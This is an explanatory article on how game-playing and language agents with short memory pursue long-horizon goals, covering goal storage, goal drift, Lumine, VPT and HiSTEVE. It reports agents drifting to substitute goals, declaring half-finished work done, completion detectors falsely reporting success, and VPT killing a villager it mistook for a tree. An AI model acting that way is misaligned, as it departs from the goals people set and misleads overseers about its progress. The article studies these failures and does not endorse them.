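# How short-memory agents sustain long-horizon goals, and what that means for goal stability

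## What it means to pursue a goal longer than one's memory

Some AI systems carry out tasks that last far longer than the part of their past they can consult. A program that plays a video game may finish a mission that takes hours with only the last few seconds of play in view. A program that writes software may work for days with only part of that work in view at any time. How such systems stay on course is a question for machine learning and cognitive science. It also matters for AI safety, because if a system does not remember its goal, the goal must be held somewhere else, and where it is held affects how easily the system loses it and who can check on it.

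A task can last far longer than an agent's memory. *Lumine* (2025) presents a ByteDance game-playing agent of the same name, which takes in the screen five times a second and completes a storyline of about five hours, or about 90,000 steps. The agent keeps at most the 20 latest steps in view, which is four seconds of play and about 0.02% of the storyline. Apart from one short written thought, it has no access to the rest. So nearly all the steps must either have stopped mattering or have left a trace that the agent can still use.

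### The parts of an agent

A cook who forgets everything more than a minute old is making lentil soup from a recipe open on the counter. He does not remember starting, but he can see chopped onions, a pot on the stove and a list of steps, and these are usually enough for him to work out what to do next.

Researchers would call the cook an agent, meaning something that repeatedly takes in information about its surroundings and acts on it towards some end. An observation is what he takes in at one moment. The environment state is the current state of the world outside him, including things he is not looking at, such as the lentils in the cupboard. The history is everything the agent has observed and done so far, whether or not it still has access to any of it. *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary* (Martin, Mince and colleagues, 2026) writes the history as the sequence h = o₁a₁, o₂a₂,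 …, pairing each observation o with the action a that followed it. The context window is the stretch of recent observations, actions and text that the agent can use when it picks its next action; the cook's is one minute long. The policy is the trained rule that turns whatever the agent currently has before it into an action. The cook's policy is his skill, such as knowing how to chop and how to tell when a pot is about to boil over.

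Xu (2026), in *AI Agent Systems*, describes an agent built on a language model as running in a loop. The system takes an observation oₜ from the environment and retrieves relevant memory mₜ from its stores. The policy π then proposes an action, aₜ ~ π(· | oₜ, mₜ), drawing it from a probability distribution that depends on oₜ and mₜ. A checking step approves or corrects the proposal, and the system then carries it out, which changes the environment and the memory before the next turn. The formula does not include the history h, so earlier events can influence the next action only through oₜ, mₜ or the training that shaped π.

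In *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of research on agents for long tasks, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) use "agent" to mean only the policy and its prompting. They call the surrounding software, which runs the loop and stores and fetches the memory, the "harness". In common usage, including Xu's, "agent" can cover both. The separation is useful because the same model completes measurably longer tasks in a better harness.

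### When the present view is enough

Over a long enough task, an agent with limited memory has to respond identically to many different pasts. Martin and colleagues define a bounded agent partly by its finite set of internal states. The number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length, so the histories eventually outnumber the states.

This does no harm if the same action is best after all of those pasts. Let x be the policy's entire input, and let q(h, a) be the expected future reward if the agent takes action a after history h and acts optimally from then on. Short memory does not reduce expected reward if, for every x, the same action maximises q(h, a) for all histories h that could have led to x.

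A cook who finds chopped onions can add them to the pot without knowing who chopped them. But he cannot tell by looking at a soup whether it has been salted, and he needs to know that to decide whether to add salt. This is partial observability, where the observation leaves out some part of the environment state that bears on the choice. According to *Lumine*, partial observability limits the many robot and game models that act on the current observation alone. Chess is almost fully observable. A stranger can take over a half-finished game by looking at the board, although the board does not show whether the king has already moved, which affects whether castling is legal, or how often the same position has come up before.

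The cook can taste the soup, an action he takes only to get information. He can also leave a sign of what he did, for instance by moving the salt to the windowsill once he has used it. Martin and colleagues use the word "artifact" for a present observation from which an agent can reliably learn something about its past, and their example is a reader who folds the corner of a page to mark her place. In the usual mathematical model of partial observability, the partially observable Markov decision process, the agent instead keeps a probability for each way the hidden part of the world might be ("90% that the soup is salted") and updates these probabilities after every observation. They can replace the full history, but they are themselves a memory that the agent has to store somewhere.

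### Five places where a goal can sit

The goal has to reach the policy at each step too. Chen and colleagues sort an agent's memory into the live prompt, external stores and the model's weights, which are the numbers set by training. A finer division helps when tracking goals, because part of the prompt stays in place while the rest drops out, and a note that the agent keeps rewriting behaves differently from a world that nobody set up as a store.

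| Where the goal sits | In the kitchen | Who can change it | How long it lasts | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained weights | The habit of finishing a dish | Whoever trains the model | Until further training | People mostly have to infer it from behaviour |
| Standing instruction | The recipe | The developer or user who wrote it | Until someone edits it or the harness drops it | The policy at every step, and the people who wrote it |
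| Recent window | The last minute | The agent, by acting; anyone who can put text or images in front of it | From seconds of video to hours of text | The policy, and people if they keep logs |
| Note the agent rewrites | A slip of paper: "salt is in, lentils next" | The agent, and anyone with access to the note | Until the next rewrite | The policy, and people who look |
| Environment | Chopped onions, a simmering pot | The agent, other people, other programs, accident | As long as nothing disturbs it | Anyone who can see it, though they may not see a goal in it |

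Goals stored in the weights are the hardest for a stray event to disturb, and also the hardest for people to inspect or correct. They tend to be general, so years of practice gave the cook a habit of finishing dishes but not the goal of making tonight's soup. An instruction is specific and easy to read, but it works only as long as the harness keeps it in the policy's context. When a harness replaces the older part of a full context window with a summary, which engineers call compaction, the summary may omit the instruction.

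A mistake in a note is hard to catch because the agent no longer remembers what happened and can't check the note against it. If the cook writes "salt is in" when it isn't, the soup stays bland unless he tastes it. The environment is a more reliable record of what has been done, but it shows much less clearly what anyone wanted. A visitor who finds chopped onions and a pot of stock can't tell whether the cook meant to make soup or stew.

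Most working agents draw on several of these places at once, so they can often continue if they lose one. A cook who loses the recipe, for example, may still be able to finish the soup using the slip of paper.

### Lost progress, lost goals and substitute goals

Suppose the recipe is still open on the counter and the cook salts the soup twice. He knows what he is making but is wrong about how far he has got. Chen and colleagues mention two failures of this kind in language agents: losing track of an earlier decision and declaring a half-finished job done.

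If the recipe slips behind the stove, then a minute later the cook sees nothing to remind him that he was making soup. He has lost the goal, and he will do whatever he usually does with chopped onions, which may well be to make an omelette.

Or the cook can see the recipe but spends the evening chopping the onions finer and finer. Chopping was a step towards making soup, and it has become a substitute goal. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) warn that language-model agents prone to drift may likewise mistake an instrumental goal (one that matters only because it serves another) for the primary one.

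The best reason to distinguish these failures is that they need different repairs. A tally of finished steps prevents double salting, but it doesn't help the cook who has lost the recipe and needs to see it again. Seeing the recipe again wouldn't help the man with the onions, who had it in front of him all along.

In *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes*, Arjmandi (2026) tried to separate two kinds of failure experimentally. In "commitment drift", the intention is missing from what the model later sees. In "binding drift", the intention is present but no longer matched to its object, as when the cook salts the kettle. Arjmandi built an agent for puzzle-like games in which ordinary code stored the plan and kept each goal matched to its object, then switched off each mechanism separately. Without the stored plan, the agent's rate of abandoning the plan rose from 0 to 1, while binding errors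 stayed at zero.

That result is weaker than it sounds. Arjmandi scored the agent without a stored plan against a plan that the software compiled in the background and never showed it, so the agent was almost certain to depart from it. The score rests on two runs of one game. Switching off the binding mechanism produced no binding errors because other code prevented them, and no version of the agent completed a level in 52 runs. The experiment does little to establish how often either failure occurs, but a single score for "drift" can still hide problems that need different repairs.

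Goal drift occurs when an agent's behaviour departs, gradually or suddenly, from the goal people gave it, without anyone changing that goal. Losing the goal and pursuing a substitute both count. A mistake made while pursuing the original goal, such as salting a dish twice, does not. Chen and colleagues similarly distinguish a shifting objective from actions that merely become less correct. The definition refers to behaviour because observers can check it. Even this can be hard because, as *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out, drift emerges gradually from actions that each look plausible at the time.

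Goal stability is how well a goal keeps steering behaviour over time, through interruptions and under pressure, including whether the agent returns to it after losing it. Returning matters because even small error rates compound over many steps. If every step carried an independent chance ε of a fatal error, an agent would get through n steps with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. With 90,000 steps and a 1 in 10,000 chance of a fatal error at each, the agent would succeed about once in 8,000 attempts. An agent that regularly finishes missions of this length either makes errors extremely rarely or, far more plausibly, recovers from most of them.

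Chen and colleagues treat this formula as a useful null model from which real agents depart. One of their examples is Vending-Bench, a 2025 test in which language models managed a vending-machine business in very long simulations. The capable models of the time made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs in which it fell into a loop and rarely recovered. These collapses had no clear link to the context window filling up, so more memory might not have prevented them.

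### Long tasks, long contexts and long-term memory

A long task, a long context and long-term memory are different things, but Chen and colleagues complain that the research literature routinely confuses the first with the other two. The length of a task is the number of decisions or actions it requires. Context length is how much text or other input a model can attend to at once. Long-term memory is a property of the whole system, and means that information available now will still be available many steps or sessions later. Any of these can occur without the others. A harness can complete a long task using a model with a small context window by summarising as it goes. A model with a huge window has no long-term memory if every session starts from nothing, and a chatbot that stores its users' preferences has long-term memory even if it never performs a long task.

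Short memory also means something different for a game agent that remembers seconds of video than for a language agent whose window holds the equivalent of whole books. The game agent constantly forgets nearly everything, so from its first minute it has to work without relying on memory. A language agent can work for a long time with its entire history in the window, and during that time it more often fails by using that history poorly. When the task outgrows the window, the harness has to select what to carry over, and information is lost at that point.

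Language agents now do work that lasts hours or days, though people measure this length in different ways. The evaluation group METR measures a task by the time a human expert would need, which may be much longer than the agent's own running time. Its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the task length at which METR predicts the agent will succeed half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports the outcome: recent models finish tasks that would take a person about a working week, and that length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

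The length of a goal can also be measured in calendar time. *Long-horizon agents and durable execution*, a 2026 article on the software engineer Martin Fowler's website, covers agents whose tasks take days or weeks, including time spent waiting for people and other systems. Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026) describes agents with no end date. Such an agent sleeps most of the time. When an event wakes it, it works through one run, saves information about what happened and goes back to sleep. It may never come close to filling its context window, but it still needs the harness to give it the goal again each time it wakes.

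## How a game agent with four seconds of visual memory finishes missions that take hours

Unlike an always-on agent, Lumine gets its goal from people only once. It starts with the sentence "Complete the main storyline mission" in its prompt, and within about 20 seconds it replaces that sentence with its own note. It never sees the original instruction again, yet it usually finishes the mission.

### One turn of the loop

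The game is *Genshin Impact*, a role-playing game in which players explore a large three-dimensional world while following a story. Every 200 milliseconds, Lumine's software takes a screenshot and passes it to a vision-language model, a neural network that takes in images as well as text. The prompts printed in *Lumine* also contain fixed directions for writing out key presses and mouse movements, followed by a slot headed "Current Objective" and then the recent screenshots, each paired with the action the model chose at the time.

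The model begins its output with a marker that determines whether it acts or thinks. On most steps it acts. Each action covers the next 200 milliseconds and consists of a mouse movement and six successive sets of keys, each held for 33 milliseconds. This control is fine enough for the model to dash up to a treasure chest, stop, and press the key that opens it.

When the situation has changed, the model writes a short thought and then an action. The software replaces the contents of the objective slot with the new thought and clears the screenshots. New screenshots then build up, and the software drops the oldest once there are more than 20. If the model goes more than 100 steps (20 seconds) without a thought, the software forces it to write one, which helps when the agent is stuck.

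Let m be the text in the objective slot, W the screenshots and actions currently in view, and π the policy. On an ordinary step the model draws an action

aₜ ~ π(· | m, W)

and on a step with a thought r it does this first:

r ~ π(· | m, W), then m ← r and W ← ∅.

At the start, m is the researchers' instruction. The model sees that instruction when it writes its first thought, but when it writes the second, it sees only the first thought and a few seconds of play. By the hundredth thought, the instruction can affect what happens only through what the model has carried forward across 99 successive thoughts. Lumine wrote 593 thoughts during the first act of the story, or about one every six seconds.

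The model learned to write these thoughts from examples by experienced players, who went through 15 hours of recordings of the first act and wrote down, in the first person, what the player was presumably thinking at key moments. A moment was key if the player faced a choice, something noticeable changed, or the previous thought no longer applied. (Many of these would be event boundaries, the moments at which people perceive one event as ending and another as beginning.) Each thought summed up the last step, described the situation and planned the next move, and was meant to guide the next 5 to 20 seconds of play. The thoughts mostly contain short-term tasks because the format has no place for the mission as a whole, although annotators could mention a mission description that they saw on the screen.

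The trained weights and the game itself also turn the errands into a storyline. The contractors who supplied the recordings had to start a new account, finish the main story of the game's first region and explore most of its map. The longest stage of training was mainly spent imitating these recordings without instructions, so the model picked up a general tendency to do what people do when working through this story. The game displays the current quest and puts a golden marker where it continues. A player who has forgotten everything can still walk towards the marker, though it sometimes misled Lumine.

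### What the thoughts and the recent frames contribute

The ByteDance team split the first act into five subtasks, such as following a companion to the city or clearing a temple. It tested four versions of the agent, each of which attempted every subtask three times.

| Screenshots in view | Writes thoughts | Runs completed | Success rate reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | 1 of 15 | 6.6% |
| 1 | Yes | 8 of 15 | 53.4% |
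| Up to 20 | No | 10 of 15 | 66.8% |
| Up to 20 | Yes | 14 of 15 | 93.4% |

The versions that write no thoughts have nothing to overwrite their instruction with, so "Complete the main storyline mission" stayed in view for the whole run. They still went after puzzles and enemies they met on the way, lost track of the main objective, and roamed without finding their way back. With the same number of screenshots, the version that lost its instruction did better than the one that kept it.

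That makes sense if the instruction was too broad to help choose the next key press. A test on shorter tasks also suggests this. The team tried two wordings of the same task on a version of the agent that had one screenshot and no thoughts. It succeeded in 20% of attempts when told to collect an object floating in the air, and in all of them when told to climb the stone pillar on the right and collect the object from the top. For iron ore, success rose from 40% to 100% when the instruction mentioned having to hit the rock first. There were only a few attempts per wording, but the differences are large. A thought supplies the same kind of detail, except that the agent has to work it out itself.

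The recent frames seem to have helped mainly with control. The model always acts on a picture about 200 milliseconds old. When a version given only one screenshot at a time moves the cursor towards a button, the next screenshot still shows the cursor in its old place, so the model repeats the movement and overshoots. A version that is also given its own last few actions can allow for the movement already under way. Turning while walking causes the same difficulty. Four seconds is plenty for this, and the improvement has little to do with remembering a goal.

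Fifteen runs per version are too few to detect small differences. Thoughts alone and frames alone came out two runs apart, which is too close to show which matters more. Even a gap as large as the one between 10 and 14 successes would turn up about one time in six if the two versions were equally good (by Fisher's exact test, treating the runs as independent). The clearest result is that the version with neither thoughts nor frames did badly.

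The versions also differed in training. Those that write thoughts had an extra 15 hours of annotated recordings, all from the act on which the team tested them, so some of their advantage may come from practice. The team also trained the versions with and without history separately. It used about 3.5 times as much computation in the first stage for those with history, because the single-screenshot model began to overfit when it went through the data repeatedly. The table therefore compares four differently trained models and doesn't show how the full agent would perform with its thoughts switched off.

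### Completion times, and games the model had never seen

The full version finished the first act in 56 minutes. Expert players, who had played the same part of the story within the previous week, averaged 53 minutes, and new players averaged 78.

The second and third acts are a better test of the thoughts because the annotators wrote none for them, although the first stage of training included recordings of these acts. Lumine finished both in 4.7 hours, while experts took 3.6 on average. It lost some time because it hadn't acquired the habits of using the game's fast travel for long distances and healing its characters, which are rare or missing in the hour of story that the annotators covered. So the thoughts carried over to new parts of the story, but Lumine's repertoire was still that of the first hour. The team did not run the versions without thoughts on these acts, so we don't know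 how far they would have got.

The model also played other games with no further training. In *Wuthering Waves*, which closely resembles *Genshin Impact*, it completed the first two story missions in 107 minutes, compared with 101 minutes for new players. In *Honkai: Star Rail*, which has turn-based fights, it needed 7 hours for a chapter that takes new players 4.7 hours. If the model's training data didn't include these stories, its weights can't contain their plots, so its direction had to come from the screen and from its written thoughts about what was there.

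Lumine did worse in *Black Myth: Wukong*, where it could not complete longer tasks. The game hides its health and status displays while the player explores, and Lumine sometimes mistook the realistic scenery for a cutscene and waited for it to end. The game also has invisible walls and much harder fights, so one can't attribute the whole failure to the hidden displays. But the failure is what one would expect of an agent that relies on the screen to know what is going on.

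### VPT, an agent with no instruction at all

Lumine starts with a sentence that names its goal, but an older agent worked without one. In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) trained a network at OpenAI to play Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and craft them into tools. They first trained it to imitate the players in about 70,000 hours of online video, then used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a policy towards actions that earn reward, to teach it to make a diamond pickaxe.

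To make a diamond pickaxe, a player has to turn logs into planks and planks into a crafting table, then make a wooden pickaxe, a stone pickaxe, a furnace, smelted iron and an iron pickaxe before they can mine diamonds. This usually takes a skilled human more than 20 minutes, or about 24,000 actions. VPT had only ten minutes per attempt. It made an iron pickaxe in over 80% of attempts and, as OpenAI reported at the time, a diamond pickaxe in 2.5%. Human players with the same objective made an iron pickaxe in 57% of attempts and a diamond pickaxe in 12%.

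VPT's only input is the game's images, so its developers could not ask it for a diamond pickaxe or any other particular item. They put the goal into the weights by rewarding every item along the chain to the pickaxe, with 1 point for a crafting table, 4 for an iron pickaxe and 8 for a diamond one. This training took about 1.4 million attempts.

A goal in the weights can be fragile during training. Baker and colleagues added a penalty for straying too far from the network that had learned from video. Without that penalty, the agent never got past logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables. They think it lost the later skills before it got far enough for those skills to earn any reward.

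In *Interpretability in Action*, Jucys, Adamopoulos and colleagues (2024) investigated how VPT identifies which step of the chain it has reached. They compare it to Clive Wearing, a musician with amnesia who could still play long piano pieces with only about seven seconds of memory. In one experiment, they gave the agent enough logs for a crafting table at the start. It usually turned them into planks and carried on, although it had not chopped down any trees. Rarely, it picked up the logs, dropped them and went looking for trees. After first seeing this, they needed more than 500 attempts to see it again. So the agent mostly determines its place in the task from the items it has, without using a memory of how it got them.

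A single image can't be the whole explanation, though. The bar at the bottom of the screen shows some of the player's tools, but VPT still worked when the researchers put items in parts of the inventory that are visible only with the menu open. Jucys and colleagues therefore looked at attention, which determines how much weight the network gives each frame when it computes its next action. VPT always gave weight to the last three or four frames, and also to a few older ones, such as the frame in which a block of stone had just broken or a message announced a new tool. These older frames may indicate what stage VPT has reached. The researchers call this speculative, and attention weights alone can't confirm it, because they show which frames the network used but not what information it took from them.

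The same study misdirected the goal by making a villager in brown clothes stand still under some leaves, so that he looked rather like a tree. In about 30% of attempts VPT punched him to death, which takes around 20 punches. The setup was contrived, and ordinary villagers ran away before much happened. Still, the training had rewarded the agent for collecting logs, and the weights held something closer to "hit brown upright things under leaves". Neither the agent nor anyone else had an instruction to check this against.

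### How far back the models can really see

Jucys and colleagues give VPT's memory as 128 frames, or 6.4 seconds at 20 frames per second. Its actual memory may be longer because of how the network stores past information.

VPT is a transformer, a network built from layers that each compute a new representation of every frame from the representations in the layer below. Suppose a layer can draw on n frames, counting the current one. The oldest of these already has a representation that drew on the n frames up to and including it. Two layers can therefore reach back over 2n − 1 frames, as *Introduction to Transformers* (2023) explains, and by the same reasoning L layers reach L(n − 1) + 1. VPT has four layers, so

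4 × (128 − 1) + 1 = 509 frames,

or about 25 seconds.

This works only if the software keeps the old representations after their frames drop out. If it recomputes everything from the latest 128 images, it can't use information from anything older. Baker and colleagues kept the old representations by using Transformer-XL, a method that lets frames draw on stored results from earlier in the same video. *Memory Gym* (2023) uses this method in another game-playing agent so that it can attend to events outside its fixed window.

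VPT's memory can reach back at most 25 seconds, and information from that far back is kept only if every layer passes it on. The attention plots, which cover 128 frames, can't show how much of it gets through. When VPT succeeds in making the pickaxe, it takes between 3 and 10 minutes, so most of the task lies outside even a 25-second memory.

To save time, Lumine's software reuses stored representations when it drops the oldest screenshot, so the representation of a frame from three seconds ago may carry traces of frames that have since gone. The software removes these traces by clearing the window at each new thought, which comes at least every 20 seconds or so. The images therefore cover only four seconds, but other information that the model has not put into words can last up to roughly 20 seconds. The traces may not have been much use anyway. *Lumine* reports that reusing stored representations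 hurt performance on long tasks, and that clearing the window at each thought largely fixed this.

### Why a longer window is not a free cure

One obstacle to giving these agents a longer visual memory is the computation it would require. Lumine's model turns each screenshot into about 1,200 tokens, the units in which it processes its input, so the 20 screenshots that cover four seconds take up about 24,000 tokens. A full minute would take 360,000. The model also has to begin its next action within 200 milliseconds, and even with only four seconds in view it needs more than half of that time on four data-centre chips.

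Yue, Salia and colleagues (2026) released Open-P2P, a family of game-playing models, in *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning*. The models run at 20 frames per second on a single high-end consumer graphics card. They shrink each frame to between one and four tokens, partly so that the model can attend to a longer history, and a sliding window limits how much it stores. The models play simple games well, but Yue and colleagues say these games don't involve complex planning. The text instructions in the training data cover a few seconds to a few minutes. Shrinking frames has not been enough to produce an agent that finishes missions lasting hours.

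The more interesting obstacle comes from training a network to imitate human players. The network learns to predict what the player did next, using anything in its input that helps, whether or not it was the player's reason for acting. Yue and colleagues borrow an example from earlier research on driving. If the network can see the car's own brake lights, it may learn to brake when they are on, since the two always go together in the recordings. When driving, it would then fail to start braking, because the lights come on only when it brakes.

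Adding history gives the agent more clues of this kind, and the easiest to rely on is the player's previous action. Suppose a player holds a key down for k frames. The rule "do the same as last time" predicts k − 1 of those frames correctly. For a two-second key press at 20 frames per second, k is 40 and the rule is right 97.5% of the time. At 5 frames per second it would be right 90% of the time, which is consistent with the remark by Yue and colleagues that the problem gets worse at higher frame rates. The rule fails on the frames where the player changes action, which are the frames that matter for an agent on a long mission.

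Baker and colleagues seem to have run into this problem. People do nothing in about 35% of Minecraft frames, but an early version of VPT's imitation model often did nothing in more than 95%. Copying may be part of the reason, though the way the model represented key presses also made a difference. In response, the researchers deleted many of the idle frames from the training data.

Hiding the previous actions from the network could also prevent copying, but Yue and colleagues kept them visible because models that saw their past actions played more like people and could keep an action going over several frames. They instead used more data, along with a small separate network that turns the main network's output into key presses. In a toy problem where they could directly measure how much the policy relied on the real causes, more data and deeper networks increased that reliance. Larger models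 and longer training had the same effect in the games, though there the measure was only approximate. Larger models and more recordings can therefore at least partly correct the copying.

On a set of 141 short tasks, versions of Lumine given several frames did much better than a version given one. Success peaked at 10 frames, or two seconds, and then fell. The ByteDance team tentatively attributes the fall to its training data. Before training, the team had removed 95% of idle and trivial actions, which left recordings in pieces typically shorter than 20 frames. The model therefore had few examples from which to learn how something four seconds ago bears on what to do now. If that is right, this filtering, the usual remedy for idling, also limited how long a memory the model could learn to use, and better data might move the peak. The long missions still used 20 frames, and the team did not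 test whether 10 would have been better there.

More history also changed the kinds of mistakes the agent made. Versions with history kept better track of objects that had moved out of view, but they more often walked up to the wrong character when the right name was plainly visible on the screen. They also pressed keys late more often, which hurt them in fights. The team suspects that the model had learned to rely more on continuing smoothly from the previous frames and less on reading the current one, a real drawback for an agent that depends on what is on the screen.

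### What a newer agent stores instead

Tang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *HiSTEVE 1.0*, went the other way and gave the part that presses the keys almost no memory. HiSTEVE, a Minecraft agent from October, has a lower model that acts 20 times a second on the current image and one short instruction. Everything that has to last longer sits in the harness. There a second model, GPT-4o, chooses the next subtask u from five inputs:

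u = P(G, O, h, S, R)

Here P is the planning model, G is the overall objective, O is the current and recent images, and h is a summary of the state of the plan. S lists the subtasks that the lower model can perform in the current situation, and R contains the memories retrieved for that situation. P receives G every time it runs, so HiSTEVE keeps the original goal separate from its running notes, whereas Lumine stores both in the same place.

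The harness has four memory stores. "Working memory", a data record that shares only its name with human working memory, holds the objective, the current subtask, progress so far, what is still missing and recent failures. "Episodic memory" logs each attempt at a subtask and its outcome. "Procedural memory" records which subtasks depend on which others, and "world memory" records landmarks and their locations. Tang and colleagues chose not to keep the full history because it would lengthen the input and fill it with unverified information.

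The harness checks whether a subtask is complete before recording progress. A small detector estimates this from four frames from the last 0.8 seconds and the lower model's internal state. If it detects completion with high confidence twice in a row, the harness takes back control and examines the images itself. It then records a success, a failure or an interruption, and decides whether to move on, try again or make a new plan. This second check is useful because, on a test set, the detector wrongly reported completion in 14% of the cases where the subtask was unfinished. GPT-5.5, which had no special training for this, did so in 20%. Lumine has no such check, so a mistaken thought that a goal has been reached goes straight into the slot that guides the next actions.

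To see what the harness adds, Tang and colleagues compared the full harness with a version that handed over control after a fixed time, using the same lower model in both. The full harness raised success on 14 long tasks from 10.7% to 25.0% and hardly changed results on short tasks. Training the lower model further with reinforcement learning raised success on one set of short tasks from 65.1% to 80.7% but left success on the long tasks at 14.3%. This suggests that an agent can get much better at individual steps without getting better at long tasks.

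It is unclear how much of the harness's gain comes from memory, because the full version also plans within the lower model's abilities, times its handovers better and checks its results. Long tasks also remain far from solved. HiSTEVE achieved the final goal in 42.9% of tasks that involve gathering resources and crafting, and in 14.3% of those that test whether it can recover when something goes wrong.

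## What the environment can remember for an agent, and what it cannot

HiSTEVE's harness records progress in stores that its developers built for that purpose. An agent can also learn about its past from surroundings that nobody designed as a memory. Biologists studied this in insects long before anyone trained a game-playing agent.

### How termites and ants use traces

Termite workers build a nest by picking up pellets of soil and dropping them somewhere else. In 1959 the biologist Pierre-Paul Grassé suggested that they take their cues from the half-built nest. A worker that finds the start of a pillar is more likely to drop its pellet there. The pillar grows, which makes the next worker more likely to add to it. Grassé used the term stigmergy for this process, in which the trace of one piece of work prompts the next, whether the same animal does it or another.

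Biologists still disagree about what the workers respond to. Computer modelers often assume a "cement pheromone", a scent that workers add to the pellets. Facchini, Rathery and colleagues (2024), in *Substrate evaporation drives collective construction in termites*, call the evidence for it weak. They gave termites unscented pellets on a disk of damp clay, with either two small pillars or a thin wall in the middle. The termites picked up pellets all over the disk but dropped them mainly on the tips of the pillars and around the disk's edge.

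The tip of a pillar is both its highest and its most sharply curved part. The top of the wall is equally high throughout but most curved at its two ends, and termites concentrated their deposits there in 7 of 11 experiments with the wall. So curvature seems to matter more than height. Water evaporates fastest from sharply curved surfaces and from the edge of the disk, and Facchini and colleagues think that the termites sense this evaporation. If so, the shape of what the termites have built so far is enough to guide the next step, and no worker has to leave a message. VPT similarly used the items it was carrying to determine its place in the task.

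An ant that has found food lays a scent trail that other ants follow. *Combining social and private information* (Freas, Buehlmann and Spetch, 2026) explains that the scent alone doesn't show which end of the trail leads home. When researchers turned a trail around by 180 degrees under leafcutter ants heading home, the ants kept walking in the direction that visual cues indicated. An ant works out the direction from landmarks or from its own running estimate of where the nest is. The trail stores the route, but only the ant's internal state determines whether its goal is to go out or to return to the nest.

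Traces can also save ants from repeating work. *The Bayesian superorganism* (Hunt, Franks and Baddeley, 2020) reanalysed recordings of 36 rock ants that had explored an empty arena one at a time, for 45 minutes each. In half of the trials, the experimenters cleaned the floor between ants. When they didn't, the ants tended to avoid their nestmates' footprints, and the colony explored the arena more efficiently. Hunt and colleagues point out that an animal needs a bigger brain, and energy to run it, to remember explored ground internally, which marks on the ground make unnecessary.

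A group can also learn this way. *From Pheromones to Policies* (2025) models worms that choose among food patches one after another and leave scent at the patch they choose. In this idealised case, the probability of choosing each patch changes according to the same equation as in cross-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning, even though no worm remembers the results of earlier choices.

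### A cart with one bit of memory

People tie a string around a finger as a reminder, or put a book by the door so that they will take it to work. In *Learning Policies with External Memory* (1999), Peshkin, Meuleau and Kaelbling tried to get reinforcement-learning agents to do something similar. They added a memory bit to the agent's input and gave the agent two more actions, one to set the bit to 1 and one to clear it to 0. The policy itself kept nothing from one step to the next, and chose each action from the current observation and the current bit.

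In one test problem, a cart has to drive along a track from an unloading stop to a loading stop and back. It can't sense whether it is carrying a load, so the stops in between look the same in both directions. One bit of memory is enough to solve this. The cart sets the bit at the unloading stop and drives right while it is set, then clears it at the loading stop and drives left while it is clear.

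The agent had to learn by trial and error how to use the bit. On a track with five stops, it found the shortest solution in most runs, though it occasionally lost that solution later. Learning became harder when the researchers added a second loading stop, where picking up a load was punished. Even an agent with a fairly good policy sometimes went there by chance while exploring. One learning method, SARSA, then lowered its estimate of every choice the agent had made on that trip, including the sensible ones, and did not reliably find a good policy. The other, VAPS, attributed more of the punishment to the unlikely choice and did well.

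Setting or clearing a bit takes the agent a step. Peshkin and colleagues considered letting it rewrite its memory alongside every ordinary action instead, but L bits would then multiply the number of possible actions by 2ᴸ. With four ordinary actions and eight bits, the agent would have 1,024 combinations to try. Lumine's developers avoided this kind of search by giving their model examples of useful notes to imitate.

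### The artifact theorem

The cart had a memory that its designers had set aside for it. Martin and colleagues study agents without one, which see only ordinary traces in their surroundings, and they give the word "artifact" an exact definition. An observation o is an artifact of a different observation o′ if the agent can observe o only after it has observed o′. In terms of probability, there is some earlier time s < t for which

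P(Oₛ = o′ | Oₜ = o) = 1.

In their example, a reader who folds the corner of a page can see a folded page, an unfolded page or something unrelated to the book. She sees a folded page only if she was reading earlier, so seeing one guarantees that she has already seen an unfolded page.

Their main result, the Artifact Reduction Theorem, is about how much of the history an agent needs. Let H be a history with m observations, where m is more than 1 and at least one of them is an artifact. Then there is a shorter sequence H′ with m − 1 observations such that

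I(Oₜ₊₁; H) = I(Oₜ₊₁; H′).

Here I stands for mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. In words, someone with the shorter sequence can predict the next observation just as well as someone with the full history.

To prove it, Martin and colleagues cross out the earlier observation o′ and call what remains H′. A standard rule then splits the information in H into two parts:

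I(Oₜ₊₁; H) = I(Oₜ₊₁; H′) + I(Oₜ₊₁; Oₛ | H′).

The last term is the information that the crossed-out observation would add to H′. This term is zero because H′ still contains the artifact, which determines what that observation was. If a history contains several artifacts, each of a different observation, one can cross out all of those observations.

The proof requires more information than a reader would normally get from a folded page. To fill in the missing entry, she has to know at which step she saw the unfolded page. In the worked example, a fold at step 5 implies an unfolded page at step 2, but a real fold doesn't show whether she put the book down yesterday or last month. The fold also has to stay in H′, so she can forget the earlier page only while she can see or remember the fold. H′ preserves only her ability to predict what she will observe next, and a fold shows where she stopped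 reading but not why she was reading the book.

### Finding a goal with and without a visible path

Martin and colleagues also propose a test for externalised memory, meaning information about the past that an agent reads from the environment instead of storing internally. An agent passes if an agent of the same design would need more capacity to do as well in a copy of the environment without artifacts. In the theory, this copy has enough added randomness that no observation guarantees that a particular earlier one occurred. In the experiments, it is the same environment without markings.

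The agents had to find an invisible goal on a 13 × 13 grid. Reaching it earned one point and sent the agent back to the start. Each cell had its own faint pattern of speckles, and in some versions the researchers drew a path or a set of shapes on top. The simplest agents used linear Q-learning, which estimates the value of an action by multiplying each pixel in view by a learned weight and adding the results. An agent with 16 weights per action saw a quarter of the cell it was in, and one with 576 saw a block of 3 × 3 cells. The researchers trained agents of each size with 30 different random seeds. The table gives the average number of times they reached the goal.

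| Markings on the grid | 16 weights per action | 64 | 256 | 400 | 576 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 184 | 1,921 | 6,842 | 6,434 | 7,784 |
| Shortest path | 6,467 | 6,969 | 9,697 | 9,272 | 9,514 |
| Path eight steps longer than necessary | 553 | 2,655 | 8,896 | 8,874 | 9,258 |
| Misleading path | 335 | 3,134 | 7,346 | 9,143 | 9,553 |
| Random path | 146 | 3,900 | 8,292 | 8,102 | 9,005 |
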